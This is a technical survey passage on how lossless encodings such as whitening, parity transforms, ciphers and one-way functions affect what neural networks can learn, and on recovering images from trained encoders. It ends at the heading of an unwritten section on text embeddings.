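Whitening is a common preprocessing step that removes correlations between features and gives the data equal variance in every direction. It multiplies the inputs by a matrix M chosen so that the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ become 1. If there are no more examples than features, and no example is a weighted sum of the others, K becomes the identity matrix, so every example has length 1 and is at right angles to every other example.

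The examples (10, 0) and (10, 1) are close together and have inner product 100. The map (a, b) → (0.1a − b, b) whitens them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have inner product 0. Its inverse is (a, b) → (10a + 10b, b). In the same way, whitening makes two nearly identical photographs of one cat as unrelated as photographs of a cat and a truck.

If M is computed from the training and test inputs together, K_train×test is 0, so the first layer's outputs on test examples never change during training. The later layers change, but their updates don't depend on the inputs. The network's predictions therefore contain no information about the test inputs or their true labels, however long it trains.

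M is nevertheless invertible on the data. In experiments with fully connected networks, Wadia and colleagues left the unused directions at their original scale, so M was invertible on the whole space. The same network could therefore undo M with some choice of weights, but nothing in training from isotropic initial weights favours those weights.

Usually people compute M from the training inputs alone. K_train is still the identity, so the later layers can't learn anything from the training inputs, but K_train×test is no longer 0. The test outputs are then

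Z_test = Z_test at the start + (change in Z_train) · K_train×test,

so the first layer treats a test example as a weighted mixture of training examples. This interpolation allows some generalisation, though less than ordinary training does.

### Results with whitened images

The experiments agree with the theory. On MNIST, Wadia and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 512 units until they labelled 99.9% of the training images correctly. When they whitened the training and test images together, the test error stayed at 90%, the rate for guessing, until the dataset had more than 276 images. The threshold is 276 rather than 784, the number of pixels, because many pixels are almost always black and the images vary appreciably in only 276 directions. Whitening based on the training images alone also gave worse results than no whitening.

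When the number of examples n exceeds the number of features d, whitening no longer removes all the information in K. Specifying K takes nd − d(d − 1)/2 numbers without whitening and (n − d)d with it. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 features, whitening lowers this count from about 7.6 million to 2.9 million with 4,000 images, but only from about 149 million to 144 million with 50,000.

This count understates the harm. On CIFAR-10, a gap of about 20% in performance between fully connected networks trained on original and whitened images remained at the largest dataset size, when examples outnumbered features by an order of magnitude. The few numbers that whitening removes describe how strongly the data vary in each direction, and gradient descent relies on them. In a linear model with squared loss and starting weights of zero, the share of the final weight that training has reached in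 a direction with variance λ after time t is

1 − e^(−λt).

At t = 0.5, training is 99% complete in a direction with λ = 10 and 5% complete in one with λ = 0.1. If the strong directions contain the signal and the weak ones mostly noise, stopping early gives a good model. After whitening, every λ is 1 and training is 39% complete in both directions, so it fits noise as fast as signal. With unlimited training time, the two models would make the same predictions, because a linear model with more examples than features has a single best solution and whitening only changes how training reaches it.

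Whitening also makes training faster. With large datasets, the fully connected networks needed about a hundredth as many passes through the data to reach the same training accuracy.

### Limits of the theorem

Generalisation fails completely only when the test inputs are whitened together with the training inputs and there are no more examples than features. Few people whiten them together, and large image collections have more examples than features. The theorem also assumes a fully connected first layer, isotropic starting weights and gradient descent, so it doesn't cover convolutional networks or Adam.

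Whitening still does some harm outside these conditions. Wadia and colleagues trained a wide convolutional network on up to 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, with the whitening computed from the training images alone. The network did worse than on the original images, even when there were more images than features, but its performance began to recover with fewer images than the theory suggests. They attribute this early recovery to the knowledge about images built into the architecture.

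An optimiser can have the same effect as an encoding. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature of the loss, and for a linear model with squared loss this gives the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened data. It is invariant to every invertible linear map of the inputs, so leaving them unwhitened doesn't help. But on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, a second-order method that applied only part of the curvature correction reached a lower test loss than gradient descent.

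Recent work on Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update to a weight matrix across directions, describes the same trade-off. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse simplified networks and conclude that Muon speeds up training but loses gradient descent's tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones. In their experiments, Muon struggled to find structure shared across tasks. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) gives a more favourable summary of the wider literature, in which the changed bias often helps on complex data.

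### How many more examples a symmetric learner needs

Invariance to rotation keeps a fully connected network from doing worse when its inputs are rotated, but it also means the network needs more training examples. A learner that does equally well on a task and on every rotated version of it can't take advantage of the coordinates in which the task is simple.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that have d coordinates, all of them 0 except one, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that coordinate. A rotation-invariant learner's prediction depends only on the inner products between the test input and the training inputs. If it is trained on fewer than d/2 examples, at least half the time the test input's nonzero coordinate was 0 in every training input. All the inner products are then 0, so its prediction is the same whether the coordinate is 1 or −1 and is wrong half the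 time. This makes its overall error at least 25%. With d = 1,000, this holds for up to 499 examples. A network that multiplies every coordinate by the same weight and adds up the results only needs to learn the sign of that weight.

Their main result concerns inputs drawn from a normal distribution, where the label says whether the squares of the first half of the coordinates add up to more than those of the second half. To reach a certain fixed accuracy, every rotation-invariant learner needs a number of examples proportional to d², while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs doesn't depend on d. A related result covers predicting a weighted sum of the squared coordinates. With d = 784, a rotation-invariant learner needs at least 154,251 examples to bring the squared error down to half that of always answering 0, while a convolutional network needs at most 784.

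Adam is invariant only to permutations, and the proven gap is smaller for such learners. The task is to tell two neighbouring white pixels on a black line from two white pixels with a gap between them. For a line of 1,000 pixels, a permutation-invariant learner needs at least 100 examples to reach an average error of 25%, while a convolutional network needs at most nine to have a 99% chance of making no errors.

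Li and colleagues prove that learning one function with a rotation-invariant learner is as hard as learning all its rotated versions with an unrestricted learner. After a secret random rotation of the inputs in the squares task, any learner, including a convolutional network, therefore needs on average a number of examples proportional to d². The fully connected network needs no more examples than before, but only because it already needed that many. A cipher can increase the number of examples needed much further.

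The same handicap appears when only a few coordinates matter. According to *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026), a rotation-invariant algorithm can't do better than a predictor that assumes in advance that every direction is equally important.

### Inputs that a learner must treat alike

Sometimes invariance rules out the right answer entirely, whatever the size of the network. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, give a one-line proof. Let L(D, w) be the score that a learner trained on dataset D gives to an input w. Suppose that the learner is invariant to a transformation τ, and that applying τ to D leaves D unchanged. Then

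L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first step holds because τ(D) = D, and the second because of the invariance. The learner must therefore give w and τ(w) the same score.

Their example is a rule about two-letter words, in which AA and GG are good and AG is bad. The training words contain no Y or Z. Let τ swap Y and Z in the second position. This changes none of the training words, so a learner that is invariant to τ must give YY and YZ the same score, although most people would immediately say that only YY is good.

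Whether a network is invariant to τ depends on how the letters are encoded. The researchers compared three encodings, each of which gives every letter its own code of 26 numbers. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers on 24 good words and 48 bad ones, using Adam, and repeated each experiment 40 times.

| Encoding of each letter | What τ does to the encodings | Scores for words with Y and Z |
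|---|---|---|
| One-hot: a single 1 in the letter's own position | permutes the coordinates | no sign of the rule |
| Random vectors of length 1, all at right angles | rotates or reflects the space | no sign of the rule |
| Three 1s in random positions | neither | YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY |

The first two encodings produce the same matrix K because both represent the letters as orthogonal vectors of length 1, so with gradient descent they would give the same predictions on average. Adam isn't invariant to rotations, so the theorem doesn't cover the second row, but the networks failed there too. In the third encoding, Y and Z can share active positions with letters from the training words, which gives the network something to generalise from, but the networks still didn't learn the rule perfectly.

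Adding even one word that ends in Y to the training set would break the symmetry. Applying τ would then change the dataset, so the proof would no longer apply.

### Encodings that depend on the label

An encoder that uses the label as well as the input can add information that the original inputs don't have, so the result that no encoding of the input alone lowers the Bayes error doesn't apply. In the XOR example, an encoder could send (x1, x2) to (x1 + 0.1y, x2), where y is the label. The four encoded points are (0, 0), (1.1, 0), (0.1, 1) and (1, 1). A network can label them perfectly by checking whether the first coordinate is a whole number. On the original points this rule always gives 0, so it is right half the time.

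Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, use this effect to protect published pictures from unauthorised training. Their simpler method changes each image x of class y to

x′ = w_y · x + b_y,

where w_y and b_y contain one number for each pixel value and are the same for all images of that class. Every entry of w_y is close to 1 and every entry of b_y is close to 0, so the changes are hard to see. The key consists of these numbers. Anyone who has it can use the published labels to subtract b_y and divide by w_y, which restores the pictures apart from small losses when pixel values exceed their allowed range.

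They choose w_y and b_y by alternating between training a network on the changed images and adjusting the two values to lower its loss further. They stop when the network makes few errors on the changed images. At that point the changes are the easiest clue to the label, so a network trained on these images learns to recognise the changes and neglects what the pictures show. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on unchanged test images.

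| Dataset | Trained on originals | Trained on locked images | Trained on unlocked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.60% | 12.38% | 90.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.46% | 8.58% | 67.16% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 81.57% | 9.97% | 81.90% |

A network trained on whitened images fails on new whitened images because training gives it nothing to generalise from. The locked images, by contrast, contain a learnable pattern, but nobody can lock a new picture without already knowing its label.

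The lock doesn't remove the original content, so training that disrupts its small changes to the images can recover some of that content. On CIFAR-10, standard augmentations such as rotating and flipping the images barely helped, but Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, raised accuracy to 43.88%. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case disturbances to every image, raised it to 65.53%. When the lock used invertible residual blocks instead of the linear map, adversarial training reached 71.78%. Earlier schemes that only add a pattern to the images were weaker, since adversarial training reached 84% to 86% on them.

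## Lossless encodings that are too hard to decode

Whitening and shuffling the pixels hinder particular combinations of architecture and training method. Some lossless encodings are too hard for gradient descent on any architecture, and no feasible published method can break a good cipher. The failure of gradient descent is easiest to see with strings of bits, where simple algebra decodes an encoding that gradient descent can't learn.

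### A label that becomes a parity

Suppose each input x is a list of n random bits, and the label is the first bit, x1. The encoder multiplies x by an n × n matrix A of zeros and ones and records only whether each result is odd or even:

z = Ax mod 2.

In this arithmetic 1 + 1 = 0, so adding two bits is the same as taking their XOR. If A has an inverse in this arithmetic, the encoder is injective and x = A⁻¹z. With three bits, for example, take

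z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x2 + x3, z3 = x1 + x2 + x3.

Then z2 + z3 = x1, because x2 and x3 each appear twice and cancel. The label was a single bit of the input, and it is now a parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s among certain bits is odd and 0 otherwise.

In general, the label is s · z mod 2, where s is the first row of A⁻¹. If A is a random invertible matrix, s is equally likely to be any list of n bits except all zeros, so the label usually depends on about half the bits of z. A linear decoder can read the label, x1, from the original data without error, but it gets no V-information about it from z when s contains two or more 1s. A small nonlinear decoder exists, because one hidden layer of 3n/2 ReLU units can compute any parity of n bits (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017, *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*).

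Algebra finds s quickly, since each labelled encoding gives one linear equation in the bits of s. In the three-bit case, suppose (1, 0, 1) has label 1, and (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) both have label 0. Then

s1 + s3 = 1
s2 + s3 = 0
s1 + s2 + s3 = 0.

Adding the second equation to the third gives s1 = 0. The first equation then gives s3 = 1, and the second gives s2 = 1, so the label is z2 + z3, as before. Gaussian elimination solves such systems for any n in about n³ steps. With exactly n random examples, the equations determine s only about 29% of the time, because some equations often follow from the others. With n + 10 examples, they determine s more than 99.9% of the time. When n = 100, 110 labelled examples are therefore almost always enough to label all 2^100 possible encodings. Given paired examples (x, z), the same method finds every row of A⁻¹, which lets us decode z back to x.

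### What gradient descent sees

To see why gradient descent fails here, write the label as y = 1 or −1, so that the parity with selection s is χ_s(z) = (−1)^(s·z). Let p(z) be the network's output, and let g(z) be its derivative with respect to one weight. For the loss ½(p(z) − y)², the gradient for that weight is

average of p(z)g(z) − average of χ_s(z)g(z),

where the averages run over all z. Only the second term depends on s. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and the squares of the second term over all possible s add up to the average of g². There are 2ⁿ choices of s, so for a random s the square of the second term is on average only 1/2ⁿ of the average of g².

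Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that when the target is a random parity of n bits, the variance of the whole gradient across targets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² bounds the average squared length of the derivative of the network's output. The bound holds for every differentiable architecture and also for common classification losses. The informative part of the gradient is therefore typically about G/2^(n/2), or 10⁻¹⁵ · G at n = 100. A gradient estimated from B examples has a random error of about G/√B, so the informative part becomes as large as the error only when B approaches 2ⁿ, which is about a billion examples at n = 30.

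One experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent every parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and around n = 30 it did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from not knowing s, since anyone who knows s can set the weights directly.

The main obstacle is flat regions of the loss rather than bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a tree-shaped network that can represent the parity of all n bits, and proves that its loss has no spurious minimum-norm local minima. But from a point where the network has "halfway" learned the parity, every descent path has order at least n/2. Roughly, this means that a small step of length t lowers the loss by at most about t^(n/2), which is far too little to show up in the gradient.

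### Statistical queries

Gradient descent shares this weakness with every method that learns only from averages. A statistical query algorithm chooses a function q(z, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives only the average of q over the data, to within a tolerance τ.

Since y is 1 or −1, any such q can be written as a(z) + b(z)y. The average of a(z) doesn't depend on s, and by the same sum-of-squares argument as before, the average of b(z)χ_s(z) is larger than τ in absolute value for at most 1/τ² choices of s. For every other s, the average of a(z) is an acceptable answer, so one query can rule out at most 1/τ² candidates. At n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of about 10³⁰ candidates, so the algorithm may need around 10²⁴ queries. Gaussian elimination uses every labelled example exactly, and each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates.

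Whether a training method counts as a statistical query algorithm depends on its batch size, the number of examples it averages over in each step. According to *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), noisy gradient descent on the full dataset is a statistical query method, while stochastic gradient descent with one example per step isn't.

The argument also assumes that s is unknown, so it doesn't explain why networks struggle with one particular parity, such as the parity of all n bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this case for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Any proof that a fixed parity is hard to learn must depend on the model and the algorithm, because some algorithm could have that parity built in. The paper reports that, in practice, the parity of all the bits is no easier to learn with gradient methods than parities of fewer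 bits.

### Parities of a few bits

If s contains only k ones, there are far fewer candidates to search. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 instead of about 10¹⁵. Identifying the right one takes only about 14 bits of information, but the number of queries that statistical query algorithms need still grows like nᵏ.

Neural networks come close to this limit. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network, most of them ordinary ReLU networks and variants with other activations, on parities of k = 2 to 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of architecture, batch size, loss and initialization they tried, there was at least one learning rate at which the network learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n proportional to k, although the exponent increased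 for larger n.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that these runs were not random searches that eventually succeeded by chance. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. Run times also depended mainly on the starting weights rather than on which examples the network saw. Their analysis shows that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others, and training gradually amplifies this difference before it affects accuracy.

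For a random matrix A, each row of the inverse has about k = n/2 ones, and training difficulty grows so quickly with k that training is infeasible. An encoder whose inverse has only a few ones in each row is much easier to learn to decode, though both encoders are lossless.

### Flipped labels

Gaussian elimination works only if the labels are exact. Suppose n = 1,000 and each label is wrong with probability 10%. The chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is 0.9^1000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a single wrong equation usually changes the solution completely. About 2,000 examples still contain enough information to identify s, and the best decoder is wrong only 10% of the time. But finding s by trying every possibility would take 2^1000 attempts.

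*Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines this problem as finding s from a matrix of known random bits and the labels, some of which an unknown error has flipped. It resembles learning with errors, which works modulo a larger number, adds small errors, and underlies much of post-quantum cryptography. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm is somewhat faster than exponential, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, but still infeasible for large n.

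Barak and colleagues describe a widely held belief that learning sparse parities takes about nᵏ steps once the labels contain even a little noise, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this. Noise harms gradient descent much less than Gaussian elimination, because gradient descent averages over many examples and doesn't need every label to be correct. In their experiments, networks could still learn sparse parities when some labels were wrong.

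### Networks built to learn parities

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if the network starts from specially constructed weights and trains on one example per step. The same holds for any family of functions that some algorithm can learn from a feasible number of examples in feasible time. The network emulates that algorithm as it trains, so for parities it can in effect perform Gaussian elimination. The initial weights depend on the family of functions but not on the particular function to be learned, and the result holds under a moderate amount of noise in the gradients.

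The same paper proves that this fails when each step averages many examples. For a network trained with gradient noise of size σ, the error on new examples is at least

½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size, and J is the total length of the gradients when the network trains on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen target functions, which is 2⁻ⁿ for random parities. With a large enough batch, the bound is close to ½, the level of random guessing. With m = 1 the bound rules nothing out, so it does not contradict the positive result.

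The two theorems are consistent with the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which concerns gradients averaged over the data and known only approximately. The construction in the theorems has little practical use. Someone who knows that the label is a parity can run Gaussian elimination directly, and the construction can't learn anything that is infeasible for every other algorithm. Abbe and Sandon say that there may be no obvious practical reason to use it.

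### Fixed masks and changing keystreams

Ciphers are lossless encodings designed to be hard to decode without the key. A stream cipher such as RC4 XORs the data with a keystream derived from the key. The result for a set of images depends on whether every image is XORed with the same piece of keystream.

If the cipher reuses the same keystream for every image, it flips the same bits in each one. When a network receives the bits as 1 and −1, each flip multiplies an input by −1, so the whole mask is a reflection. As the previous section showed, a reflection makes no difference on average to gradient descent on a fully connected network. Masks are more disruptive when the network receives each pixel's eight bits as a single brightness value. For example, XOR with 128 turns the neighbouring values 127 and 128 into 255 and 0. But most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so each position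 still has two common values, which a network can usually distinguish easily.

Hauptmann and Adler (2020), in *On the unreasonable effectiveness of CNNs*, trained a standard convolutional network to remove a fixed mask from small colour photographs. The mask came from AES, the most widely used modern cipher, in a mode that works as a stream cipher. They trained on 90,000 pairs of encrypted and original photographs and tested on 10,000 others. The restored pictures reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.0 decibels, compared with 11.8 for always outputting the average training image. They were blurry and some colours were wrong, but their subjects were recognisable. Anyone with one such pair can do better without a network, because XORing the two images gives the mask. Hauptmann and Adler stress that safe encryption changes the key and the starting value, so they had not cracked AES.

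If every image instead gets a new, truly random mask, an encrypted image is equally likely to be any string of bits, whatever the original was. It has no mutual information with the label, so no decoder without the masks can beat guessing. The guarantee for lossless encoders doesn't apply, because the encrypted image is no longer a fixed function of the original, and recovering the original requires both the encrypted image and its mask.

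A real keystream is generated from a short key, so someone with unlimited computing power could try every key. But a network that learned to predict labels from the encrypted images could be used to tell the keystream from random bits, which no feasible method can do if the cipher is secure.

The way a cipher handles blocks of data also matters. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, which for MNIST means 16 neighbouring pixels. In electronic codebook mode it encrypts each block separately, so equal blocks give equal results under the same key. *Investigating Protection of Deep Learning Visual Features on ECB Encrypted Images* found that a network could classify MNIST digits encrypted this way with about 80% accuracy, but only under the key used in training. In cipher block chaining, the result for each block also depends on the encrypted blocks before it. In *Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving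 Machine Learning*, Balinsky, Krzemiński and Balinsky (2025) trained a fully connected network on digits encrypted in this mode and compared using one key for all images with using a new key for each.

| MNIST images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not encrypted (Balinsky and colleagues) | 98.11% |
| AES, blocks encrypted separately, one key | about 80% |
| AES, chained blocks, one key and starting value | 36.88% |
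| AES, a new key for each image | 9.56% |

Balinsky and colleagues don't identify what the network learned in the chained case, but the encryption mode suggests an explanation. Two images that begin with the same blocks encrypt identically up to the first block where they differ. Most digits have several blank rows at the top, so the encrypted image shows where the first stroke appears, which gives some information about the digit.

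Shared keys also help a network recover the image itself. In *On the Security of Pixel-Based Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a network reconstructed photographs that had been encrypted pixel by pixel. On a scale where identical images score 1, the reconstructions had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.17 when all images shared a key and 0.04 when they didn't.

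### Two results close to guessing

Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that a cipher is responsible. Sanaullah, Attaullah and Jungeblut (2024), in *Trade-offs Between Privacy and Performance in Encrypted Datasets using Machine Learning Models*, trained a convolutional network on MNIST. It reached 99.25% accuracy on the original images, 96.70% after XOR with a single integer key, and 11.35% with a method labelled "S.Cipher" in the results table. We would expect the XOR result from a fixed mask. The text describes a substitution cipher that adds the same number to every pixel and wraps around at the maximum, although "S.Cipher" seems to be short for "stream cipher". The substitution is as fixed as the XOR mask, so a changing keystream can't explain the low accuracy.

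The likelier explanation is a scaling error. The paper reports that the shifted pixels had a mean of 0.1966 and a variance of 0.0000015. These are almost exactly the values we get by scaling the MNIST test pixels to between 0 and 1, adding 50, and then dividing by 255. Every pixel would then lie between 0.196 and 0.200, which leaves the network almost no contrast to learn from. The encoding would still be lossless, and rescaling the pixels would probably restore most of the accuracy. The 11.35% accuracy is exactly the share of 1s among the MNIST test digits, so the network probably answered 1 for every image.

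Chang and colleagues got near-chance accuracy with RC4, but this result is harder to interpret because they don't say whether they used the same keystream for every image. If they did, we would expect accuracy well above chance, at least on MNIST, since networks learn from MNIST even after a fixed shuffle or a fixed AES encryption. The low accuracy therefore suggests that the keystream continued from one image to the next or that the key changed, though a preprocessing error like the one above could also explain it. In any of these cases, the experiment is weak evidence that a network can't learn from a fixed lossless encoding.

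### One-way functions

A secret-key cipher is hard to decode because the decoder lacks the key. Some encodings appear to be hard to decode even for someone who knows everything about the encoder. A one-way function is easy to compute, but any feasible algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces a given typical output. If the function is also injective, each output has exactly one correct decoding, but finding it is still infeasible for typical outputs.

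A lossless encoding can hide a label from every feasible method. Let x and r be random lists of n bits, and let f be an injective one-way function on such lists. The encoder sends (x, r) to (f(x), r), and the label is r · x mod 2. The label is easy to compute from the original input, since r marks which bits of x to add. Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that any feasible method that predicts the label from the encoding noticeably better than guessing could be used to recover x from f(x), which is infeasible because f is one-way. More training examples don't help, because anyone can already generate them by choosing x and r and computing f(x).

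The encoder can itself be a neural network. For bits a and b, 1 − a computes NOT and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND, so a ReLU network can compute anything a digital circuit can. If an injective one-way function exists, some ReLU network is therefore lossless on bit strings but infeasible to invert, even for someone who has all its weights. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) proposes neural networks as candidates for a related property, collision resistance, which means that it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output.

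Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The hardness of practical ciphers is likewise a conjecture, supported by many failed attempts to break them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards (Anthropic, 2026).

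### Inverting a network whose weights are known

The difficulty of inverting an ordinary ReLU network depends on its depth and weights. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) studies networks that turn a short code into a picture or other long output, and how to find a code that produces a given output. With one layer, the active units give equations and the inactive units give inequalities, so finding a code is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

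Deciding whether a two-layer network can produce a given output is NP-complete when its inputs are restricted to 1 and −1. The proof turns a logic formula made of clauses such as "a or b or c" into a network, with 1 for true and −1 for false. For this clause, the unit ReLU(−a − b − c − 2) outputs 1 if all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. The network adds up one such unit for each clause, so its output is the number of clauses that fail. It therefore outputs 0 for some input exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and no known algorithm can efficiently decide that for all formulas.

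Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-complete with real-valued inputs, for networks with four layers and two outputs. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) describes how a network can rule out values between true and false. The network limits each input to the range from −1 to 1 and adds up the absolute values as a second output. With n inputs, this sum equals n only if every limited value is 1 or −1. The paper also shows that exact inversion takes time exponential in the size of the code if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Roughly, this hypothesis is that no algorithm for satisfying general logic formulas is much faster than trying every assignment.

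These theorems don't show that lossless networks are hard to invert. The networks in the proofs have only one or two outputs and map many inputs to the same output, and the hard problem is deciding whether any input produces a given output. If an injective network produced the encoding, we already know that exactly one input does. The argument from one-way functions covers that case, but it depends on an unproved assumption.

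Networks with random weights are easy to invert. For an input fixed before the weights are drawn, a single Gaussian layer 2.1 times as wide as the input is enough. Lei and colleagues prove that a deep network can also be inverted if each layer is wider than the last by the same ratio. Solving linear equations layer by layer then recovers the input in polynomial time with high probability. Leaky ReLU networks are even easier to invert because each unit has a simple inverse.

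The layer-by-layer method still works on noisy output under stronger conditions, including that each layer has at least five times as many units as inputs, and the bound on the error in the recovered code grows by a constant factor with each layer. Trained networks are neither random nor built from logic formulas, so neither kind of theorem can be used to predict how hard they are to invert. They are usually inverted by gradient descent. Lei and colleagues report that it took several minutes on average to find the code for one MNIST image, sometimes with several restarts.

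## Recovering images and text from a network's internal representations

Theorems about random networks and the hardest networks to invert don't establish how well people can invert trained networks, so the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers have recovered photographs from image encoders, passages from text embeddings and complete prompts from the hidden states of language models. How closely the recovered inputs match the originals depends on which encodings the researchers have and whether they can check a guess.

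### Searching for a match and training a decoder

As the first section described, someone with the encoder's weights can search for an input that matches the encoding, and someone with paired examples can train a decoder. The search adjusts a guess x to minimise

ℓ(f(x), z) + λG(x),

where ℓ measures the distance between the guess's encoding and the target encoding z, G is a penalty on unlikely inputs, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Training a decoder works even if the encoder isn't differentiable.

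The two methods behave differently when several inputs share an encoding. For example, the encoder that sends each XOR point to the product x1x2 gives three of the four points the encoding 0. A search among the points can end at any of the three, and a penalty on large values makes it end at (0, 0). A decoder trained with squared error returns their average, (⅓, ⅓), which isn't one of the inputs. If training instead rewards outputs that look like real data, the decoder returns one of the three points, but it is the wrong one two times out of three.

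Anyone who can run the encoder can check a recovered input by encoding it and comparing the result with the original encoding. A clear mismatch proves that the recovered input is wrong, but a match proves that it is right only if no other input has nearly the same encoding. The check is therefore weak for photographs, because many small changes to the pixels barely affect the encoding. It is much stronger for prompts, which consist of tokens from a fixed list and usually have clearly separate hidden states.

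### Early image inversions

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the search method to convolutional networks. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised either the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, which discourages extreme values, or total variation, which favours pictures made of uniform patches. The 2015 paper found that several layers keep photographically accurate information about the image. It also argued that when a search has many possible answers, collecting them reveals which images the network treats as equivalent.

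Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders instead. These recovered the colours and rough contours of a photograph from a network's higher layers, and even from the probabilities the network assigned to each category. The pictures were too smooth, which *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes to the decoders averaging all possible reconstructions, as in the XOR example.

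### Representation autoencoders

Newer decoders produce sharp pictures. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) took image encoders that other researchers had trained for recognition, kept their weights fixed and trained only a decoder. The loss has three terms: the average pixel difference between the original and restored pictures, the difference between their features in a pretrained network, and an adversarial term, for which a second network learns to tell restored pictures from real ones while the decoder learns to fool it.

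The encoder turns a picture of 256 × 256 pixels into 256 tokens of 768 numbers each. The total, 196,608 numbers, equals the number of pixel values in the picture, so the size of the encoding doesn't force any loss. SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are trained together, compresses the same picture to 4,096 numbers.

Zheng and colleagues measured reconstruction with rFID, the Fréchet Inception Distance between the reconstructed and original ImageNet validation images. SD-VAE scored 0.62. The decoders scored 0.53 with SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text; 0.49 with DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; and 0.16 with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. A larger decoder improved reconstruction, but a larger DINOv2 encoder didn't.

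rFID compares the two collections of pictures as wholes, so a low score doesn't mean that each picture matches its original. A decoder that restored every photograph perfectly but returned them in the wrong order would score a perfect 0. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares each picture with its own original. It is 10 log₁₀(M²/E) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value and E the mean squared error, so higher is better. *Hyperspherical Autoencoder for High-Fidelity Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) reports that the representation autoencoder does slightly better than SD-VAE on rFID (0.59 against 0.62) but much worse on PSNR (18.94 decibels against 26.04). These PSNRs correspond to typical pixel errors of about 11% and 5% of the brightness range. The representation autoencoder's pictures look real, but some of their detail isn't in the originals.

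Several papers from 2026 recover more of the true detail from encoders with fixed weights. *DecQ* (2026) adds eight small queries that collect detail from the encoder's middle layers, raising PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76 decibels with 3.9% more computation. *Hyperspherical Autoencoder for High-Fidelity Image Reconstruction and Generation* replaces the encoder's first step, which cuts the picture into patches, on the hypothesis that this step loses fine detail irreversibly. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, leave the encoder unchanged and sum the outputs of its last 23 layers. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, use the same 23 layers but train the decoder differently.

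| Method | rFID (lower is better) | PSNR in decibels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.60 | 18.93 |
| New patch step | 0.78 | 25.20 |
| Sum of 23 layers | 0.18 | 27.03 |
| Average of 23 layers, decoder of Du and colleagues | 0.42 | 27.52 |

The sum of layers scored better than the new patch step while still using the original one, so most of the detail can't be lost in the original patch step. The sum has as many numbers as the last layer, and a linear classifier recognised objects about equally well from either (85.2% and 85.4%). These results don't show whether the last layer has lost the fine detail or only holds it in a form that is harder to decode.

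The last two rows also show the two scores disagreeing, since the decoder of Du and colleagues is closer to the originals but has the worse rFID. They wanted a decoder that tolerates errors. An ordinary decoder sees only the exact average of the layers during training, and leaving a single early layer out of that average cost it up to 3 decibels, which doubles the squared error. For a small error δ in the encoding, the expected squared error in the pixels is approximately

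tr(JᵀJ · C),

where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives and C is the average of δδᵀ. The damage is therefore greatest when the encoding errors point in directions to which the decoder is sensitive. Du and colleagues trained their decoder on averages of randomly chosen layers, and the loss from leaving out a layer fell below 0.5 decibels.

### Text embeddings

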